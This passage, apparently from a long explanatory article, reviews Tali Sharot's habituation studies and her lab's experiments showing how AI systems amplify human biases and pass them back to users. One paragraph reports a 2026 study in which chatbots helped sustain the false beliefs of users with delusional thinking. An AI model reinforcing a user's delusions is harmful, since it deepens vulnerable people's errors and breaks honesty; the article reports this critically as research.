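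The 159 people in the analysis walked further along the virtual plank as the turns went on, while their anxiety and excitement fell. Just under half stepped off the plank at least once, which the researchers counted as the greatest possible risk. Practice at balancing can't explain the change, because when the researchers put the plank at ground level for another 30 people, 29 walked to the end on their first turn, compared with eight of the 159 who walked it at a height.

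People whose anxiety or excitement faded faster also increased their risks faster. Their initial anxiety made no difference. Haj-Ali and colleagues suggest that people hold back less as their anxiety fades, and that fading excitement leads them to take bigger risks to get the thrill back. The links were modest. How fast anxiety faded accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in how fast risk-taking grew, and how fast excitement faded accounted for about 3 per cent.

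The study was not preregistered, so the researchers had not publicly committed to an analysis plan in advance, and the result is a correlation. Another explanation is that people learned from each turn that the virtual drop was harmless, which would make them both calmer and bolder without the calm causing the boldness. The experiment also lacks the bodily measure that Engelmann and Fehr had called for. Haj-Ali and colleagues began recording skin conductance, but the equipment failed after 53 people, so the findings about emotion rely on what volunteers said they felt.

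### From individuals to societies

Both experiments followed individuals through a single session, but Sharot and Sunstein apply habituation to whole societies over years. One of their examples, which Shelf Awareness' *Look Again* (2024) highlights, is the rise of Nazism. People may well accept in small steps a change they would have resisted all at once. But people under a dictatorship may also keep quiet out of fear, and an observer could easily mistake their silence for habituation.

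In a short, mostly admiring reader's review, *A Compelling But Somewhat Flawed Book*, Waber accepts the book's argument about individuals but doubts that habituation helps explain systemic racism. Waber also complains that many of the book's examples of people getting used to the pandemic ignore those on low incomes. A shop worker who went in every day in 2020 may have been as frightened in December as in March, but kept going because the rent was due.

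## How did her laboratory come to study AI, and what has it found?

While Sharot and Sunstein were writing about habituation, her lab was studying how the internet changes what people believe and how they feel. Sharot doesn't seem to have published an account of why the lab then turned to AI. The lab was probably interested in both technologies because they respond to their users and change them in turn.

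One project concerned social media, where "likes" reward popular posts whether or not they are true. In *Changing the Incentive Structure of Social Media Platforms to Halt the Spread of Misinformation* (2023), Globig, Holtz and Sharot found that adding "trust" and "distrust" buttons could reduce the spread of false posts.

Christopher Kelly, who had tested the theory of information seeking with Sharot, also studied web browsing with her. They found that people with poorer mental health browse more negative content, the Affective Brain Lab reported in its news. Their 2024 paper is titled *Web-Browsing Patterns Reflect and Shape Mood and Mental Health*. If browsing does both, someone who feels low may choose negative pages and then feel worse. The Sunday Times headline, "Doom scrolling really does make you more depressed", which is listed on the lab's *Press* page, covers only the effect of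 browsing on mood. Kelly and Sharot also developed a browser plug-in that labels pages by their content, and argued for such labels in a TIME essay in November 2024. Kelly has since moved to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, according to TIME's *Tali Sharot and Christopher A. Kelly*.

### Why people might learn faster from AI

Sharot did the lab's main AI research with Moshe Glickman, then a postdoctoral researcher there. In *AI-induced hyper-learning in humans*, a review of earlier studies, Glickman and Sharot (2024) argue that people learn from AI much as they learn from each other, but sometimes faster. They call this "hyper-learning" and give three reasons for it.

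The first reason is that AI's errors are more consistent than a person's, so people pick them up faster. If a friend overestimates house prices by 10 per cent on average, but is far too high one day and too low the next, it would take a long time to pick up the friend's habit. People would learn the same error much sooner from a program that is 10 per cent too high every time. Second, AI can process more data than a person can, which helps it produce persuasive arguments. Third, people believe AI knows more than they do in some fields, so they give its answers more weight.

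Hyper-learning can be useful, since people may pick up new ways of solving problems and not only errors. Glickman and Sharot tested the effects of clearer signals and perceived knowledge, but not of persuasive arguments, because the programs they used gave answers without reasons.

### From people to AI and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) appeared online in December 2024 and in print the next year. Glickman and Sharot tested a total of 1,401 people in experiments on the human–AI feedback loop, a cycle in which an AI system learns a human bias, amplifies it, and passes the larger bias to the people who use it.

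They began with a very small bias. Fifty volunteers each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second each, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces, taken from earlier research, blended sad and happy expressions in different proportions, so every array had a correct answer. That answer was "more sad" for half the arrays, but the volunteers gave it for 53 per cent. Most of the bias came from the first quarter of the task, when the figure was 57 per cent. It then fell to 52 per cent, so people seemed to be correcting themselves with practice.

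Glickman and Sharot then used all 5,000 answers to train a convolutional neural network, a kind of AI program that learns to classify images from labelled examples. The network classified 65 per cent of 300 new arrays as "more sad", although only half of them were. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, it was 96 per cent accurate and showed almost no bias, so the bias had come from the human answers.

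The next 50 volunteers first did the task alone and called 49.9 per cent of the arrays "more sad". They then judged 300 more. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. When the network disagreed, they switched about a third of the time.

The more important measure was the answer the volunteers gave before seeing the network's. On average, 56.3 per cent of these first answers were "more sad", and the figure reached 61.4 per cent in the last of six blocks. The volunteers had learned the network's bias and were applying it to new faces, since they could not have copied an answer they had not yet seen.

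Glickman and Sharot tested whether people would pass on a bias in the same way by putting other volunteers in the network's place. These volunteers studied 100 of the original answers and then judged new arrays by themselves. They called 54.8 per cent "more sad", which was not reliably different from the original 53 per cent. Another 50 people then worked with this group's answers, and their rate of "more sad" answers barely changed, from 50.6 to 51.5 per cent.

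### Why the network enlarged the bias

Training rewards a network for matching its labels as often as possible, and exaggerating a bias can be the best way to do that. Suppose 53 per cent of the labels are "sad" but assigned at random, so the faces give no clue. The network then does best by always answering "sad", which matches the labels 53 per cent of the time.

A network that answers "sad" only 53 per cent of the time will be right less often than one that always answers "sad". Its answer and the label will both be "sad" in about 28 per cent of cases (0.53 × 0.53) and both "happy" in about 22 per cent (0.47 × 0.47), so it will be right about 50.2 per cent of the time. Always answering "sad" is right 53 per cent of the time, but it turns a three-point bias towards "sad" into a 50-point one.

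Glickman and Sharot trained a network on labels like these, and it did classify every array as "more sad". When they instead used correct labels, with a few switched to create the same three-point lean, the network's lean stayed at three points. The volunteers' real answers, which were right 63 per cent of the time, produced an intermediate lean of 15 points. Small biases grow most when the data are noisy, so an AI system should exaggerate them less if it is trained on more reliable judgements.

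The network trained on human answers was right about 66 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the people it had learned from. Trusting it was therefore defensible, even though it was more biased than they were. Glickman and Sharot similarly write that learning from an AI system can be rational if a person believes the system is better at the task.

### The answers or the label?

People who worked with the network saw more biased answers than those who worked with other people, but they also knew that the answers came from AI. To separate the two influences, Glickman and Sharot ran the experiment twice more with false labels. One group saw the network's answers and believed they came from a person, while the other saw human answers and believed they came from an AI system.

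| Source of the answers | Label | Rise in "more sad" first answers | Switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 32.7% |
| AI | Human | 3.9 points | 16.8% |
| Human | AI | 2.5 points | 31.8% |
| Human | Human | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11.3% |

People were almost three times as likely to switch their answers after a disagreement when a label led them to think that the human answers came from AI. What they learned over time depended more on the answers themselves than on the label. The label also made the learned bias grow faster, but the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

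The result supports the idea that people learn more from AI partly because they think it knows more. It is less clear whether AI's less noisy answers also contribute. The network's answers were much more biased than the human ones, so people may have learned more only because there was more bias to learn. The "human partner" also combined six answers from each of 50 people, although volunteers believed the answers came from one person. A single person with a consistent bias might have influenced them more.

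Glickman and Sharot tested only one round of the loop. They did not train a second network on the answers of people influenced by the first, so they have not shown that the bias would keep growing. The "snowball effect" in their summary is a reasonable prediction from the two steps they tested.

### Moving dots and financial managers

The second main experiment began with people who had no measurable bias. Its 120 volunteers watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated the percentage going from left to right. They then did the task with three simple programs in turn. One was always right, another overestimated by an average of 25 points, and the third made errors just as large but in both directions. On each round, volunteers decided how much weight to give the program before they saw its answer.

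With the biased program, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 at the start. The program with scattered errors caused no reliable shift. The accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. These changes were small but grew with practice. In a follow-up, 50 people who worked only with the biased program for five blocks shifted by an average of five points, and another 50 who worked only with the accurate one reduced their error by about 3.6 points.

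The volunteers said the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot measured an equal influence from both. That makes the bias harder to resist, since people are unlikely to guard against an influence they haven't noticed.

For a more realistic test, Glickman and Sharot used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. They asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 per cent of the results showed White men, although men of all races hold 44 per cent of these jobs in the United States.

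Volunteers looked at six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times before and 100 times after seeing the AI images, which appeared three at a time for a second and a half. Volunteers chose the White man 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing the images and 38.2 per cent afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

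A follow-up produced the same result, so the images probably changed people's choices. But no group saw ordinary photographs with the same proportion of White men, and those might have had just as much effect. Volunteers also knew the images were supposed to show financial managers before they answered a question about that job, so some may have treated the images as a hint about the answer the researchers expected.

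None of the experiments tested whether the biases last. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge this but add that even a temporary effect could matter because so many people use AI. They wrote the dot programs by hand to control the errors exactly, so that experiment shows how people respond to a biased adviser but not how real AI systems behave. Stable Diffusion is a real system, but it belongs to an older generation of AI and can't hold a conversation.

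### Does the loop also occur with newer AI?

Chatbots can argue, agree with their users and refer back to earlier messages, so they might influence people more than a one-word judgment of a face does. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for influence in both directions in more than 390,000 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the messages much better than one in which the influence came mainly from the person.

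The chatbots' effect on the people lasted longer than the people's effect on the chatbots, which was strong but brief. The chatbots' earlier messages also strongly shaped their later ones, which helped sustain false beliefs. This is closer to a complete loop than anything in the 2024 study and offers some evidence that the influence can persist. However, Mehta and colleagues chose these users because of their delusions, so the results may not apply to most people. They also analysed existing conversations and could not control what either side wrote.

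Experiments on hiring provide evidence about more ordinary users. According to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), participants who worked with a moderately biased system favoured whichever racial group it favoured, and to almost exactly the same degree. The paper describes a loop much like Glickman and Sharot's, in which biased decisions become training data for the next model. The hiring result supports the claim that AI bias passes to people, at least while the system is advising them. People who follow a recommendation may still judge differently when they work alone, which is why Glickman and Sharot measured the answers people gave before seeing the network's.

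Evidence from forecasting suggests the opposite. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of human forecasters and language models across different kinds of question. Before the release of ChatGPT, the two patterns of error had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. After the release, the correlation fell to −0.28. If forecasters had absorbed the models' biases, it should have stayed high or risen.

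The mix of questions may have changed over the same period, so the fall doesn't prove that chatbots had no influence. The high figure before ChatGPT fits the first half of the loop, in which models learn biases from people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that the main danger is a chatbot confirming a person's existing error, so that they never correct it. Glickman and Sharot's face experiment was slightly different, because the volunteers' small bias had disappeared with practice and the network brought it back.

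In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the suggestions but presented them as coming from AI. People who had expressed doubts about AI in an earlier survey found more of the errors, while those who liked automation accepted too many incorrect figures. Paying participants for accuracy had no consistent effect, and participants let more errors through when correcting them required extra work.

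Glickman and Sharot had suggested that making people aware of AI bias might reduce its influence, and called for tests of this. Beck and colleagues' finding is encouraging but inconclusive. They measured people's existing scepticism rather than inducing it, and sceptics may simply be more careful readers.

### What has Sharot said about AI?

Glickman, the first author of both AI papers, has taken the post at Bar-Ilan University, but the Affective Brain Lab still lists "AI-Human Interaction" among the current highlights on its *Research* page. Its *Join Us* page presents the lab's link with UCL's Minds and Machines Initiative as a benefit for doctoral students. Sharot's own profile gives her other offices but lists no role in the initiative.

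Her clearest statements on AI are in her papers with Glickman. The two write that not all AI systems are biased and that accurate ones can improve human judgement. They think developers have a greater responsibility than before, because a biased system may change its users as well as give them bad answers. They are particularly concerned about children, whose ideas are easier to change. They also argue that reducing bias in AI could reduce it in people.

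News articles about her research cover a wider range of AI topics. In autumn 2026 the Affective Brain Lab added two articles with "AI" in their headlines to its list of press coverage: "Workers worry AI will take jobs – just not theirs" (29 September) and "Climate crisis, AI, inequality: What the world needs now is optimism" (15 October). The headlines are the journalists' own, and are not evidence that Sharot has made a prediction about jobs or recommended optimism as a response to AI.

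Others had already used her work to explain attitudes to AI and jobs. Berman, Daly and colleagues surveyed 767 knowledge workers for the consultancy Irrational Labs (*The AI Workplace*, 2025). Eight per cent thought AI would replace them in their own jobs, but 29 per cent thought it would replace workers in other industries. Berman and colleagues called this "mathematically impossible" and attributed it partly to optimism bias, citing Sharot.

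The figures could reflect accurate beliefs. "Workers in other industries" covers far more people than one's own job does, and someone in a fairly safe job can correctly expect others to lose theirs. Shah and colleagues had raised much the same objection to Sharot's belief-updating experiments. The survey may have found some real optimism, but confirming this would require comparing each worker's answer with the actual risk to that worker's job.
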